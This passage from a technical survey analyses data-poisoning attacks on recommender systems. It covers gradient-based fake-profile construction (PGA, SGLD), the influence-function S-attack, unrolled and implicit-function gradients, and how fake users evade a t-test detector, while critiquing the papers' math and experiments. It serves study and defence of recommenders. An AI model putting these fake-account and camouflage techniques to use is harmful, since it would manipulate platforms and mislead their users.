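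However, the optimized attack was not much better than random ratings. A self-described expert reviewer saw little difference between the error curves for the optimized and uniform attacks until fake profiles reached 10 or even 15 percent, or roughly 14,000 to 21,000 fake accounts for 138,000 real users. The reviewer questioned whether anyone could add that many and whether the gain justified the extra computation. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer agreed that worst-case attacks are worth studying, but still considered an attack more impressive when it needs few capabilities.

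The second set of curves shows the target's average predicted rating as the share of fake users grows. Both PGA and SGLD raised it more than the uniform attack did, with and without the light-trace penalty. The same reviewer called the uniform attack a strawman here because it isn't designed to favor the target. The derivatives support that objection. For ordinary matrix factorization and pure promotion, PGA leaves its random fillers unchanged, so it differs from the uniform attack only in how it rates the target. The old random attack would have been a fairer baseline, because it gives the target the maximum rating without computing any gradient. Without that comparison, the curves can't show that the optimization raised the target's predicted rating more than the maximum rating alone would have.

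In demotion, an attacker who cared only about lowering the target's average brought it from 0.8 to about $-0.3$. With the penalty on disturbing other predictions, the average fell only to about $-0.1$. Much of this difference comes from the objective itself. With a target weight of 2, the best change for a user who has not rated the film is a drop of exactly one point, which would take a prediction of 0.8 to $-0.2$.

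The experiments on nuclear-norm minimization, which takes more computation, used a subset of 1,000 users and 1,700 films and showed similar patterns. All of these results are predicted ratings and prediction errors. Hit ratios for PGA come from later studies that used it as a baseline.

To see whether a defender could recognize the fake users, Li and colleagues ran a paired t-test comparing the items rated by fake and real users. The test distinguished PGA's fake users from real ones (p < 0.05) but found no clear difference for SGLD with $\beta=0.6$ (p ≈ 0.7). With a limit of 25 items per fake user, raising $\beta$ lowered the p-value and made the attack more effective, as intended.

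The p-value of 0.7 is weaker evidence of good camouflage than it may seem. Li and colleagues chose $\beta=0.6$ because the p-value settled near 0.7 there, so they tuned the attack to the test they reported. A high p-value also means only that the test did not detect a difference between the groups, not that they are alike. The t-test compares which items users rate, while a detector trained on examples of fake users can use other features of their ratings. Li and colleagues suggested that a defender look for unusual correlations among a user's ratings, or train several models on random samples of the data and combine them, but they tested neither idea.

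## Attacking top-N lists and choosing influential real users

Li and colleagues' integrity attack raises a target item's predicted ratings across all real users, whether or not the item appears in anyone's top-N list. In 2020, Fang and colleagues introduced an attack on matrix factorization that targets these lists directly. They named it the S-attack, after the set $S$ of real users whose lists the attacker optimizes for. They choose $S$ using influence functions, a technique from robust statistics that estimates how much a single training example affects a trained model.

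### A smooth loss for top-N lists

Because the hit ratio has no useful gradient, Fang and colleagues minimize a loss that compares the target with each item on a real user's current list. For one fake user $v$, the loss is

$$\sum_{u\in S}\sum_{i\in\Gamma_u} g\left(\hat r_{ui}-\hat r_{ut}\right) + \rho\sum_i |\tilde r_{vi}|, \qquad g(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x/b}}$$

The fake ratings $\tilde r_{vi}$ can take any value from 0 to the maximum. Each comparison adds nearly 1 to the loss while the target's predicted rating is below the listed item's, and nearly 0 once it is above. The second sum is a sparsity penalty with weight $\rho$, which pushes most of the ratings toward zero because a fake user may rate only $n$ fillers.

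With lists of ten items, a user adds about 10 to the loss when the target item scores far below everything on their list. Overtaking the tenth item lowers this to about 9, and HR@10 counts only this step. The loss falls by about another 9 as the target passes the other nine items. Fang and colleagues intended higher places to count for more, but this means the loss can favor moving the target from tenth to first for one user over getting it onto a second user's list.

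The width $b$ controls how sharply $g$ switches from 0 to 1. At the default of 0.01, the slope of $g$ is 25 when the two predicted ratings are equal, about 0.005 when the target's is 0.1 stars lower, and about $10^{-50}$ when it is 1.2 stars lower. In the earlier example, where the tenth item's predicted rating was 4.3, raising the target's from 3.1 to 4.2 would barely change the loss. The loss therefore has a usable slope only for users whose lists the target is already close to entering. A larger $b$ would make the slope usable for more users, but the loss would approximate the hit ratio less closely.

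### From optimized ratings to a list of fillers

Optimizing all the fake users together would be a very large problem, so Fang and colleagues build them one at a time:

1. Choose the set $S$ of real users.
2. Minimize the loss over the ratings of one new fake user, who at this stage can rate any item in the catalog.
3. Keep the $n$ items with the largest ratings as fillers.
4. Give the target the maximum rating.
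5. Draw a rating for each filler from a normal distribution with that item's mean and variance among real users.
6. Add the fake user to the data, and go back to step 2 until there are $m$ fake users.

Each new fake user therefore takes the earlier ones into account, but the algorithm never goes back to revise those.

Steps 4 and 5 discard every rating that the optimization computed and keep only the choice of fillers. On the music data, step 2 produces 15,442 numbers for each fake user, and the attack uses them only to choose 20 items. The resulting profile is otherwise the same as one from Lam and Riedl's average attack. Fang and colleagues replace the optimized ratings because they may not resemble those of real people.

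### Which fillers receive a gradient

To compute the gradient in step 2, Fang and colleagues use Li and colleagues' approximation, in which a fake rating changes only the vector of the item it belongs to. Unlike in the pure promotion attack, some fillers do receive a gradient here, because the loss also contains the predicted ratings of the items that compete with the target. For a filler $j$ with a positive rating, the gradient is

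$$\sum_{u\in S:\; j\in\Gamma_u} g'\left(\hat r_{uj}-\hat r_{ut}\right)\, x_u^\top A_j^{-1} z_v \;+\; \rho$$

where $z_v$ is the fake user's vector and $A_j$ is the same matrix as in the previous section. The sum is empty unless item $j$ is on the list of at least one user in $S$. With 400 selected users and ten items per list, at most 4,000 different items can qualify, and fewer do because lists overlap. At least 74 percent of the items in the music data, and 84 percent of the 25,229 in the Yelp data, receive nothing but the sparsity penalty.

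Even for an item that qualifies, the gradient usually lowers the rating. If the fake user's tastes resemble those of the people who have the item on their lists, a higher rating would strengthen one of the target's competitors. The optimizer raises the rating only when the fake user's tastes oppose theirs strongly enough to outweigh the penalty, because a high rating from such a user pushes the competitor down. The printed formulas favor only these items as fillers. If there are fewer than 20, the remaining places go to items the optimization has no information about, in an order that depends on the starting values.

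These formulas, like Li and colleagues', leave out how fillers shape the fake user's own vector. Step 5 also weakens the effect they do include, since it replaces a high rating meant to push a competitor down with an ordinary one. The fake user's vector changes too, because in step 2 Fang and colleagues fit it to a rating for every item in the catalog and treat each zero as a real rating of 0, while the finished fake user has 21 ratings and no zeros.

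### Influence functions for a recommender

The set $S$ comes from a separate calculation. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one rating were missing from the training data, without retraining the model. Write $\theta$ for all the latent vectors together and $\ell((k,j),\theta)$ for the loss on the rating that user $k$ gave item $j$. Training minimizes the average loss over the $|\mathcal{E}|$ observed ratings. Now give the rating $(k,j)$ a small extra weight $\zeta$. The gradient is still zero at the new optimum:

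$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{(u,i)\in\mathcal{E}}\nabla\ell((u,i),\theta^*) + \zeta\,\nabla\ell((k,j),\theta^*) = 0$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\zeta$ at $\zeta=0$. The first term changes only because $\theta^*$ moves, and it does so at the rate $H\,d\theta^*/d\zeta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. The second term contributes $\nabla\ell((k,j),\theta^*)$. Solving for the movement gives

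$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\zeta} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell((k,j),\theta^*)$$

Removing the rating is the same as setting $\zeta=-1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If the slope stayed constant all the way to removal, real user $o$'s predicted rating of the target would change by

$$\Phi_{kj,o} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\,\nabla\hat r_{ot}^\top\, H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell((k,j),\theta^*)$$

Fang and colleagues add up the absolute values of these changes over all real users $o$ and all the items that user $k$ rated:

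$$\pi(k,t) = \sum_{j\in\Omega_k}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{U}} \left|\Phi_{kj,o}\right|$$

They then take the 400 real users with the largest $\pi(k,t)$ as $S$. They use the influence function only to choose which real users' lists enter the loss, never to score fake users or fake ratings.

This score has some flaws. Because it uses absolute values, two ratings whose effects cancel still count in full, and people with many ratings tend to score higher. People who have already rated the target are also likely to score high, since their ratings directly shape the target's vector, but the system will never recommend the target to them. Such people can fill only a few of the 400 places, though, because an average item has about six ratings in the music data and 20 in the Yelp data.

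More importantly, a user who affects the target's predictions isn't necessarily one whose list the target can easily enter. Fang and colleagues justify the selection by analogy with studies in which dropping uninformative training examples improved a model. But the S-attack keeps all users in the training data. It leaves the unselected users out of the attacker's objective only, and they still count toward the hit ratio.

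### Inverting a very large, singular Hessian

With 64 factors for each user and item, the model for the music data has $(8{,}844+15{,}442)\times64$, or about 1.55 million, parameters. Its Hessian has about 2.4 trillion entries, which would take nearly 10 terabytes at four bytes each. The usual workaround is to solve $Hv=\nabla\hat r_{ot}$ with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that needs only products of $H$ with vectors, so the full matrix never has to be stored.

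Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Latent Factor Models for Recommendation with Influence Functions*, had already applied this method to recommenders to show people which of their past ratings led to a recommendation. On MovieLens-1M with 64 factors, computing the influences on one predicted rating took 371 seconds. They cut this to 1.26 seconds by limiting the computation to the 128 numbers in that user's and item's vectors and the ratings that involve either of them.

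The S-attack needs a separate calculation of this kind for each of the 8,844 real users, because the absolute value inside the sum over $o$ prevents the attacker from combining them. At 371 seconds each, the calculations would take 38 days for a single target item. Fang and colleagues do not explain how they inverted the Hessian, but they presumably used a shortcut. With the 2018 shortcut, a user's rating of any item other than the target would affect only that user's own prediction, so for most users the score would mainly measure how sensitive their own predicted rating of the target is.

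A more basic difficulty is that $H$ has no inverse. The loss depends on the latent vectors only through their inner products and lengths, and neither changes if all the vectors rotate together. In the earlier two-factor example, a user with vector (2, 0) and an item with vector (0.8, 0) have a predicted rating of 1.6. Rotating both by 90 degrees, to (0, 2) and (0, 0.8), leaves the rating at 1.6. Rotating a best solution therefore gives another equally good one, so the loss is flat in every direction that corresponds to a rotation. With 64 factors in use, there are $64\times63/2=2{,}016$ independent directions, and $H$ has a zero eigenvalue for each.

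The influence of a rating is still well defined. A rotation doesn't change any predicted rating or the loss on any single rating, so both gradients in the formula for $\Phi$ are orthogonal to the flat directions that rotations create. If these are the only flat directions, the equation $Hv=\nabla\ell((k,j),\theta^*)$ still has solutions, and any two of them differ only along a flat direction, so $\nabla\hat r_{ot}^\top v$ is the same for every solution.

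A pseudo-inverse gives the shortest of these solutions by working only in directions in which the loss has curvature. *TLXML* (Mitsuka, Golestan and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way for meta-learning, in which a model learns from many tasks how to adapt to new ones. The definition deliberately leaves out how the starting point and training algorithm affect the model's position along the flat directions. This omission is harmless for rotations in matrix factorization, because rotating the user and item factors together doesn't change the predicted ratings.

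Damping, which replaces $H$ with $H+\gamma I$ for a small $\gamma$, also works. In a direction with curvature $h$, it divides by $h+\gamma$ instead of $h$. In a flat direction, it divides zero by $\gamma$, which gives zero. Cheng and colleagues used $\gamma=10^{-6}$. $\gamma$ must stay well below the nonzero curvatures. These are small in the full Hessian because it averages over all ratings, and a typical user supplies very few of them.

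This argument requires training to have reached a minimum. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out that early stopping or a non-convex loss often leaves a Hessian that is singular or has negative eigenvalues. The usual substitute is a damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the part of the second derivatives that can make the curvature negative. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that this version computes the proximal Bregman response, which is the change in the trained model when one example gains weight while penalties hold the parameters and predictions near their current values. A model retrained from a new random start may reach a different solution, and this problem also affects matrix factorization.

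### How accurate the estimates are for single ratings

Cheng and colleagues checked their shortcut against retraining. For each of 100 predicted ratings, they removed the training rating with the largest estimated effect, retrained the model several times and averaged the results. For matrix factorization, the correlations between estimated and actual changes were 0.99 on Yelp data and 0.98 on MovieLens. For neural collaborative filtering, where they ignored changes to the network's shared weights, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.92.

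These results are good, but they cover only the largest effects. Cheng and colleagues left out smaller ones because the randomness of retraining would have obscured them. Even large effects can be small in absolute terms. In their worked example, the model predicted that a user with 53 ratings would give *The Lion King* 4.04 stars, and removing the most influential of those ratings would have changed the prediction by an estimated 0.036. The S-attack adds up many such estimates, most of them smaller than any in the test.

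### Why the approximation guarantee adds nothing

Fang and colleagues define the influence of a set of users as the sum of their individual scores, $F(S,t)=\sum_{k\in S}\pi(k,t)$. They describe finding the best set of 400 as NP-hard, and propose a greedy algorithm that adds the highest-scoring remaining user until the set is full. They prove that $F$ is submodular, meaning that adding a user to a larger set never helps more than adding the same user to a smaller one. A standard theorem guarantees that if a submodular function never decreases as the set grows, a greedy algorithm reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible value.

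The proof is correct, but its 63 percent guarantee is weaker than what the algorithm achieves. In a sum, each user adds the same amount whatever set they join, so there are no diminishing returns, and no set of 400 users can have a larger sum than the 400 with the largest scores. Sorting the users once therefore solves the problem exactly. Fang and colleagues describe the algorithm as recomputing the remaining users' influence after each choice, but under their definition the scores would not change.

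The hard problem is finding the set of users whose removal would actually change the target's predictions most, because the joint effect of removing several users can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose only two users have rated an item, each has a single factor of 3, and both gave it 3 stars. With $\lambda=1$ and the user factors fixed, the item's factor is $18/19$, or about 0.947. Removing one user lowers it only to 0.9, because the other user's rating remains. Removing both lowers it to zero. The joint effect is 20 times the effect of removing one user and 10 times the sum of the two separate effects.

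The influence function does worse than exact removal here because it uses only the slope at the starting point. It estimates that removing one user lowers the factor by about 0.025, but the true figure is 0.047. For removing both users, it estimates 0.05, but the true figure is 0.947. The example also shows that the guarantee doesn't apply to real effects, since a submodular function that starts at zero can't assign a pair of users more than the sum of their individual values.

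Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, analyze this problem in linear regression and call the pattern in the example amplification. For $c$ identical data points, the joint effect is $c(1-h)/(1-ch)$ times the effect of one, where the leverage $h$ measures how strongly a point pulls the fit toward itself. In the example, $h=9/19$ and $c=2$, which gives the factor of 20. They also describe cancellation, where removing a second point undoes part of the effect of removing the first. Either can make a ranking by individual effects pick the wrong set, even when every individual effect is exact. As a partial remedy, they recommend recomputing the effects after each removal. To do this, the S-attack would have to remove each chosen user and update the model before scoring the rest, which the printed algorithm does not do.

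*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for regressions in which only one coefficient matters, where the effect of removing a set of data points is one sum divided by another. The algorithm guesses the largest achievable ratio, uses the guess to score each point separately, and selects the $k$ points with the highest scores. It then uses that set's actual ratio as the next guess and repeats until the set stops changing. Each round takes time proportional to the number of points, whereas checking every set of 10 points out of 100 would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. Fitting an item's single latent factor with user vectors fixed is a regression of this type. With 64 factors, the denominator becomes a matrix and the method no longer applies.

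In practice, additive estimates often rank groups well even when they get the sizes of the effects wrong. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression models on five datasets and removed 1,700 groups of training points from each, ranging from 0.25 to 25 percent of the data. The estimates had large errors and usually understated the actual effects, but their rank correlations with those effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. This evidence is mildly encouraging because the S-attack needs only a ranking, and 400 users are 4.5 percent of those in the music data, which is within the range tested. However, matrix factorization is not convex, unlike logistic regression. Ranking ready-made groups is also easier than finding the most extreme group, where the errors that Hu and colleagues describe matter most.

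### What selecting influential users gains

Fang and colleagues ran the attack with three choices of $S$: the 400 most influential users, all real users, and 400 users chosen at random. These are two of their comparisons by HR@10, each averaged over ten target items:

| Users whose lists the attack optimizes for | Amazon music, 1% attack size | Yelp, 0.5% attack size |
|---|---|---|
| 400 most influential | 0.2567 | 0.2262 |
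| All real users | 0.2492 | 0.2304 |
| 400 at random | 0.2054 | 0.1647 |

On the music data, optimizing for influential users instead of all users put the target item on about 66 more lists out of 8,844. On Yelp, it put the target on about 48 fewer out of 11,534. Across both datasets and five attack sizes, using influential users did better in nine of ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.019. Fang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between runs or target items, so some of these differences could be noise. The nine better results also aren't independent, since they come from only two datasets.

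Random selection did worse than using all users in all ten comparisons, by between 0.015 and 0.066. An attacker who can optimize for only 400 users should therefore choose them carefully rather than at random. The loss then covers about a twentieth of the users, but this saves less computation than that fraction suggests, because the attacker still has to train the model on everyone's ratings and also compute the influence scores.

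The experiment can't show that influence functions are the right way to choose users. The score grows with the number of ratings, so the 400 most active users might have worked as well. The 400 users whose lists the target was closest to entering might have too. Neither comparison appears in the paper. Cutting $S$ from 8,844 users to 400 also makes the sparsity penalty about 22 times as strong relative to the rest of the loss, so the comparison with all users changes both the set of users and the penalty's relative strength, a problem that the comparison with random users doesn't have.

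The gradient formulas don't easily explain the gap between influential and random users. In both versions, the fake users give the target the maximum rating and draw their other ratings in the same way, so only the choice of fillers can explain the difference. But the formulas produce a signal for few items and favor even fewer as fillers. Either those few fillers are unusually effective, or the code computes more of the gradient than the paper's formulas describe.

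A variant keeps all real users in the loss and weights each one by $\pi(k,t)$ divided by the total. It did better than selecting 400 users in nine of ten comparisons, again by small amounts. The exception was the music data at an attack size of 1 percent, where its HR@10 of 0.2436 was also below the result for unweighted users. Fang and colleagues also tried the selection on a recommender that ranks items by random walks over a graph of users and items. Optimizing an earlier attack for 400 influential users improved it in eight of ten comparisons, by at most 0.016.

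### Later attacks that estimate influence

Other attacks use influence functions to judge the poisoned data itself. In *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020), the attacker trains a reinforcement learning agent to choose each fake user's next action. The agent's reward is the estimated change in the target's score when a new fake action is given a weight of about $1/N$ in the training data, where $N$ is the number of examples. With this estimate, the attacker doesn't have to retrain the simulated recommenders after every trial. In matrix factorization, however, the gradient for a fake action depends on the fake user's vector, and a new user doesn't have one until the model has trained on that user's data.

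Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on Amazon beauty products, with 20 target items and 20 target users. With fake users equal to 3 percent of real ones, the average share of target users who saw a target item in their top ten reached 0.055, or about one in 20, on one recommender. Simple recipes for fake users achieved much less. The researchers did not compare the influence estimates with actual retraining, so the result doesn't show how much the estimates contributed.

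Du, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Precision Profile Pollution Attack on Sequential Recommenders via Influence Function*, avoid the missing vector by changing real users' histories, for example through malware. For each user, they estimate how adding each item in the catalog would affect the target, insert the item with the best estimated effect, and repeat. The attack outperformed its competitors on five datasets, but it requires far more access than opening fake accounts.

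Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems*, also choose which real users to aim at, but without influence functions. They estimate how much each additional fake user raises the chance that the target item enters a particular person's list. To do so, they attack a surrogate model about ten times with different random seeds and count the successes. A dynamic programming algorithm then divides the available fake users among the people the attacker wants to reach. If the attacker has no surrogate, the method instead uses a count of how many other users connect the person to the target item through shared items.

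In one test, Wang and colleagues targeted 100 hard-to-reach people with an existing attack that generates fake profiles using a neural network. When the attack ignored differences in difficulty, HR@10 was 0.31. Dividing the fake users according to the shared-item count raised it to 0.44, and using the surrogate raised it to 0.59. With 50 people, the gain from the surrogate was smaller, from 0.24 to 0.32, or from 12 people to 16. They did not test their method against selection by influence scores.

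## Differentiating through the training run

PGA and the S-attack both hold the user vectors fixed, so they don't account for how a fake user's fillers affect that user's own vector. In 2020 Tang and colleagues removed this restriction by differentiating through the training run, a technique called unrolling. Training is a long series of small updates, and the chain rule can link the final model to the fake data through all of them. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related technique, back-gradient descent, for poisoning neural networks.

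Tang and colleagues' main surrogate is weighted regularized matrix factorization (WRMF), a version for implicit data. It fits every cell of the table but gives ones more weight than zeros. In their first experiment, ones had a weight of 20 and zeros had a weight of 1.

### From one training step to the whole run

Let $\theta_l$ stand for all the latent vectors after $l$ training steps and $\eta$ for the step size. One step of gradient descent is

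$$\theta_{l+1} = \theta_l - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_l;\, R\cup\tilde R)$$

The fake data $\tilde R$ appear only in the training loss, not in a real user's predicted score $x_u^\top y_i$, so they can change that score only by changing the trained vectors. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud, 2019) calls problems with this structure "pure-response".

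Differentiating the step with respect to the fake data gives

$$\frac{d\theta_{l+1}}{d\tilde R} = (I-\eta H_l)\,\frac{d\theta_l}{d\tilde R} - \eta M_l$$

Here $H_l$ is the Hessian of the training loss at $\theta_l$. The mixed second derivative $M_l$ measures how the loss's gradient changes when a fake entry changes. The first term carries forward the effect of the fake data on earlier steps, and the second adds the data's direct effect on the current step. The starting vectors don't depend on the fake data, so the derivative begins at zero.

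After $T$ steps, the gradient of the attacker's loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is

$$\nabla_{\tilde R}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\eta\sum_{l=0}^{T-1} M_l^\top (I-\eta H_{l+1})\cdots(I-\eta H_{T-1})\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_T)$$

A program evaluates this from right to left, working back from the final model one training step at a time. Each multiplication produces a vector, and automatic differentiation can compute a Hessian times a vector without building the Hessian. Tang and colleagues trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter. This changes the formula for a step but not the procedure.

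The derivative builds up over training steps in the earlier one-factor example, which has three honest raters and two fake users who each rate the item 2. With the users' factors fixed and a step size of 0.05, each step applies $y \leftarrow 0.7y + 0.15$, and $y$ settles at 0.5. The derivative of $y$ with respect to one fake rating follows $d \leftarrow 0.7d + 0.05$. It is 0.05 after one step, about 0.139 after five and 0.162 after ten, and it approaches $1/6$, the value from the stationarity conditions.

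Unrolling has an advantage when training also updates the user vectors. In one step, a filler rating changes the fake user's vector and the filler item's vector. In the next, the fake user's new vector changes the target's vector, and the filler item's new vector changes those of real users. An attacker therefore has to unroll at least two steps for a filler rating to affect the target's predicted scores. With one step, the filler rating's gradient reflects only the filler item's own predicted scores, as in the earlier approximation.

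### The promotion loss and the threshold

To promote item $t$, Tang and colleagues minimize a cross-entropy loss over all real users:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}\log p_{ut}, \qquad p_{ut}=\frac{\exp(\hat r_{ut})}{\sum_i \exp(\hat r_{ui})}$$

The loss falls as the target's predicted score rises relative to other items' scores. Its slope with respect to $\hat r_{ut}$ is $p_{ut}-1$. Unlike the slope of the S-attack's loss, this doesn't vanish when the target is far from entering user $u$'s recommendation list.

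It also barely distinguishes those users from users whose lists the target is close to entering. WRMF's predictions lie mostly between 0 and 1. With 300 items and predictions in that range, $p_{ut}$ can't exceed about 0.009, so the slope is between $-1$ and $-0.99$ for every user. In effect, the attacker maximizes the sum, over users, of the target's predicted score minus the user's average score across the catalog. That is close to Li and colleagues' integrity objective and has the same weakness when used in place of the hit ratio.

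The loss is still in common use. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation*, list it as a standard objective alongside the S-attack's pairwise loss, which avoids summing over the whole catalog. They point out that both losses can push items people want down the rankings, and that the resulting drop in accuracy may expose the attack.

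A gradient step turns the zeros and ones of the fake data into fractions. Tang and colleagues convert them back with a threshold, setting values of at least 0.2 to 1 and all others to 0. In the printed algorithm this happens after every update, so small changes never accumulate. A 0 has to gain at least 0.2 in a single update to become a 1, and a 1 has to lose more than 0.8 to become a 0. The threshold also doesn't limit how many items a fake user interacts with. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, instead keep a fixed number of each fake user's highest-scoring items, equal to the average for real users.

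The training weights cause another mismatch. While a fake entry is 0, its error has weight 1, and the gradient measures the response to a small increase at that weight. Thresholding the entry to 1 raises the weight to 20. If the weights stay fixed during differentiation, the gradient understates the immediate effect of adding an item by a factor of up to 20. The gradient that Tang and colleagues call exact is exact only for a problem in which the entries vary continuously.

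### Memory and time

The backward pass needs the vectors from every training step, in reverse order. Ordinary training keeps only the latest vectors, but full unrolling stores all $T$ versions, so memory grows in proportion to $Tm$ for a model with $m$ parameters. With 128 factors, 13,000 users and 14,000 items, $m$ is about 3.5 million, which takes 14 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. Storing 100 steps takes 1.4 gigabytes, and storing 1,000 takes 14 gigabytes. Adam triples these figures because it also keeps two running averages per parameter.

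Time grows with $T$ too, since the backward pass processes every step. The attacker repeats the training run and the backward pass for each update of the fake data. With 100 training steps and 50 updates, the attacker computes 5,000 forward steps and 5,000 backward steps.

Full unrolling doesn't have to store every step, however. *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) describes checkpointing, which saves the model only every $\sqrt T$ steps of a $T$-step run and recomputes the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. For 100 steps, this means holding about 20 versions of the model instead of 100. The gradient stays exact, but the computation takes about twice as long.

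### The implicit-function formula

A different exact method ignores the path that training took. It differentiates the stationarity conditions, as PGA does, but lets all the vectors change together. This gives $H\,d\theta^*/d\tilde R + M = 0$, and therefore

$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\tilde R} = -H^{-1}M, \qquad \nabla_{\tilde R}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -M^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

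This is the implicit function theorem, with the Hessian $H$ and mixed derivative $M$ evaluated at the minimum. The attacker solves $Hv=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ once and multiplies $v$ by $-M^\top$ to get the gradient with respect to every fake entry. Influence functions use the same formula, with the weight of a training example in place of a fake rating. The S-attack requires a separate solve for each real user, but one is enough here because the loss is summed over all users.

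Lorraine and colleagues show that unrolling converges to this formula. Near the end of training, $H_l$ and $M_l$ hardly change, so the sum in the unrolled gradient becomes a geometric series:

$$\eta\left[I+(I-\eta H)+(I-\eta H)^2+\cdots\right] = H^{-1}$$

In the one-factor example, it is $0.05\times(1+0.7+0.49+\cdots)=1/6$. Unrolling $K$ steps around the minimum is equivalent to keeping the first $K$ terms.

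When training stops early, unrolling still gives the derivative of the run that took place, but the implicit formula assumes a minimum that the run may not have reached. Shaban and colleagues note that the formula's error is then uncontrolled, and the result may not even point in a direction that lowers the loss. At a minimum, though, the formula is more efficient. If the steepest curvature is 100 times the shallowest, 20 iterations of conjugate gradients reduce the error bound for the implicit formula to about 12 percent of its initial value, while 20 unrolled steps reduce the bound for unrolling only to about 82 percent.

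These bounds assume that the loss curves upward in every direction. In matrix factorization, rotations create flat directions, but these do no more harm here than they do to influence functions.

### What the cheaper gradients leave out

Truncated unrolling traces back through only the last $K$ steps. Under the same curvature assumption, Shaban and colleagues prove that the truncation error shrinks exponentially as $K$ grows. In their experiments on other learning problems, truncation usually performed about as well as full unrolling and took half the computing time. It saves more memory than time because the attacker must still run all $T$ training steps forward. *Memory-Efficient Gradient Unrolling for Large-Scale Bi-level Optimization* (2024) warns that when memory allows only a few steps, the resulting bias can be large.

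With $K=1$, truncation amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with a multiple of the identity matrix, which *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) calls Jacobian-free backpropagation. Shaban and colleagues prove that even this version can converge to a point where the true gradient is zero, but only if, among other conditions, the outer variables directly affect every trained parameter in a single step. Fake data do not meet that condition, because no real user's update contains a fake rating.

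The block-by-block approximation behind PGA also follows from the implicit formula. The full Hessian has a diagonal block for each user and each item, and off-diagonal blocks for the interactions between them. Dropping the off-diagonal blocks leaves a small matrix to invert for each user or item vector and reproduces all of Li and colleagues' derivatives, including the zero derivative for real users. The dropped blocks contain the interactions through which a fake user's fillers affect the target.

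Tang and colleagues also built a surrogate that needs no unrolling, an item-based autoencoder. For each item, the network compresses the column of zeros and ones from all users, real and fake, into a short vector, then expands that vector into a predicted score for each user. Because the fake data are an input to the prediction, the attacker's loss has a nonzero partial derivative with respect to them even when the network's weights are fixed. Computing this derivative takes almost no extra time or memory.

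This derivative leaves out how training on the fake data would change the weights, and it treats each item separately. A fake user's entry for a filler appears only in that filler's column, so with the weights fixed, the entry can change only that filler's predicted scores. The entry can therefore help the target only by lowering a competitor's scores, which is the same limitation as in the block approximation. An attacker can include the effect of training by adding unrolled steps.

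| Gradient | Effects it includes | Effects it leaves out | Model versions kept in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full unrolling | All effects of the fake data during the surrogate's training run | None for that run | $T$, or about $2\sqrt T$ with checkpointing |
| Truncated unrolling | Effects through the last $K$ steps | Effects through earlier steps | $K$ |
| Implicit-function formula | All effects on the final minimum | Effects of stopping before the minimum | One, plus working vectors for the linear system |
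| Block approximation | Each vector's own response to the fake ratings | Interactions between vectors | One |
| Autoencoder's partial derivative | Changes to an item's input column | Changes to the network's weights | One |

### The synthetic test

Tang and colleagues compared different amounts of unrolling on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. To generate the data, they took inner products of random vectors of length 20 and entered a 1 wherever the product passed a threshold, which left 88 percent of the cells empty. WRMF, with 16 factors and 100 training steps, was both the surrogate and the victim model. They updated the fake data 50 times and repeated the experiment from five initializations.

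With full unrolling, the target appeared in the top 10 recommendations for about 511 of the 900 real users, an HR@10 of 0.568. Unrolling and storing only about 5 percent of the steps gave an HR@10 of 0.368, or about 331 users, which is 65 percent of the hit ratio with full unrolling. Tang and colleagues caution that this proportion may differ for other datasets and surrogates. The attack hardly changed how well WRMF recommended items that real users had chosen.

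The hit ratios are weak evidence about real sites. The fake users equal 11 percent of the real ones, while many later experiments use 1 percent. A top-10 list covers about 1/30 of this catalog, compared with about 1/370 of the films in MovieLens-1M. The comparison between short and full unrolling is more informative, since both used the same data and number of fake users.

With the autoencoder, unrolling many steps made the attack much stronger than using the partial derivative alone, but unrolling all 100 did not make it strongest. Tang and colleagues suggest that the problem has many local optima and that a slightly wrong gradient can act like mild noise, which helps the search reach a better optimum. Noise often helps stochastic gradient descent in this way.

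They did not test that explanation. Truncation always omits the same early steps, so its error is systematic, not random. The threshold could also be responsible, since a more accurate gradient for fractional entries does not necessarily lead to a better choice of zeros and ones.

### Whether earlier attacks ignored the trained parameters

Tang and colleagues split the attacker's gradient into the fake data's direct effect on the loss and its indirect effect through the trained parameters. They write that all earlier studies "completely ignored" the indirect effect, and so treated the trained parameters as independent of the fake data.

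That is wrong for PGA, because Li and colleagues set only the real users' derivatives to zero. In WRMF and ordinary matrix factorization, the direct effect is zero, so an attack that ignored the second part entirely would have no gradient.

The disagreement comes partly from what counts as a parameter. Tang and colleagues explain later in their paper that when WRMF is trained with alternating least squares, its predictions depend explicitly on the data if the user vectors are held constant, and they call the resulting derivative direct. This treats the item vectors as part of the prediction formula, because the last update computes them from the user vectors and the ratings. Under that definition, Li and colleagues ignored only how the user vectors change with the data. Their method can also be seen as unrolling the last half-step of alternating least squares.

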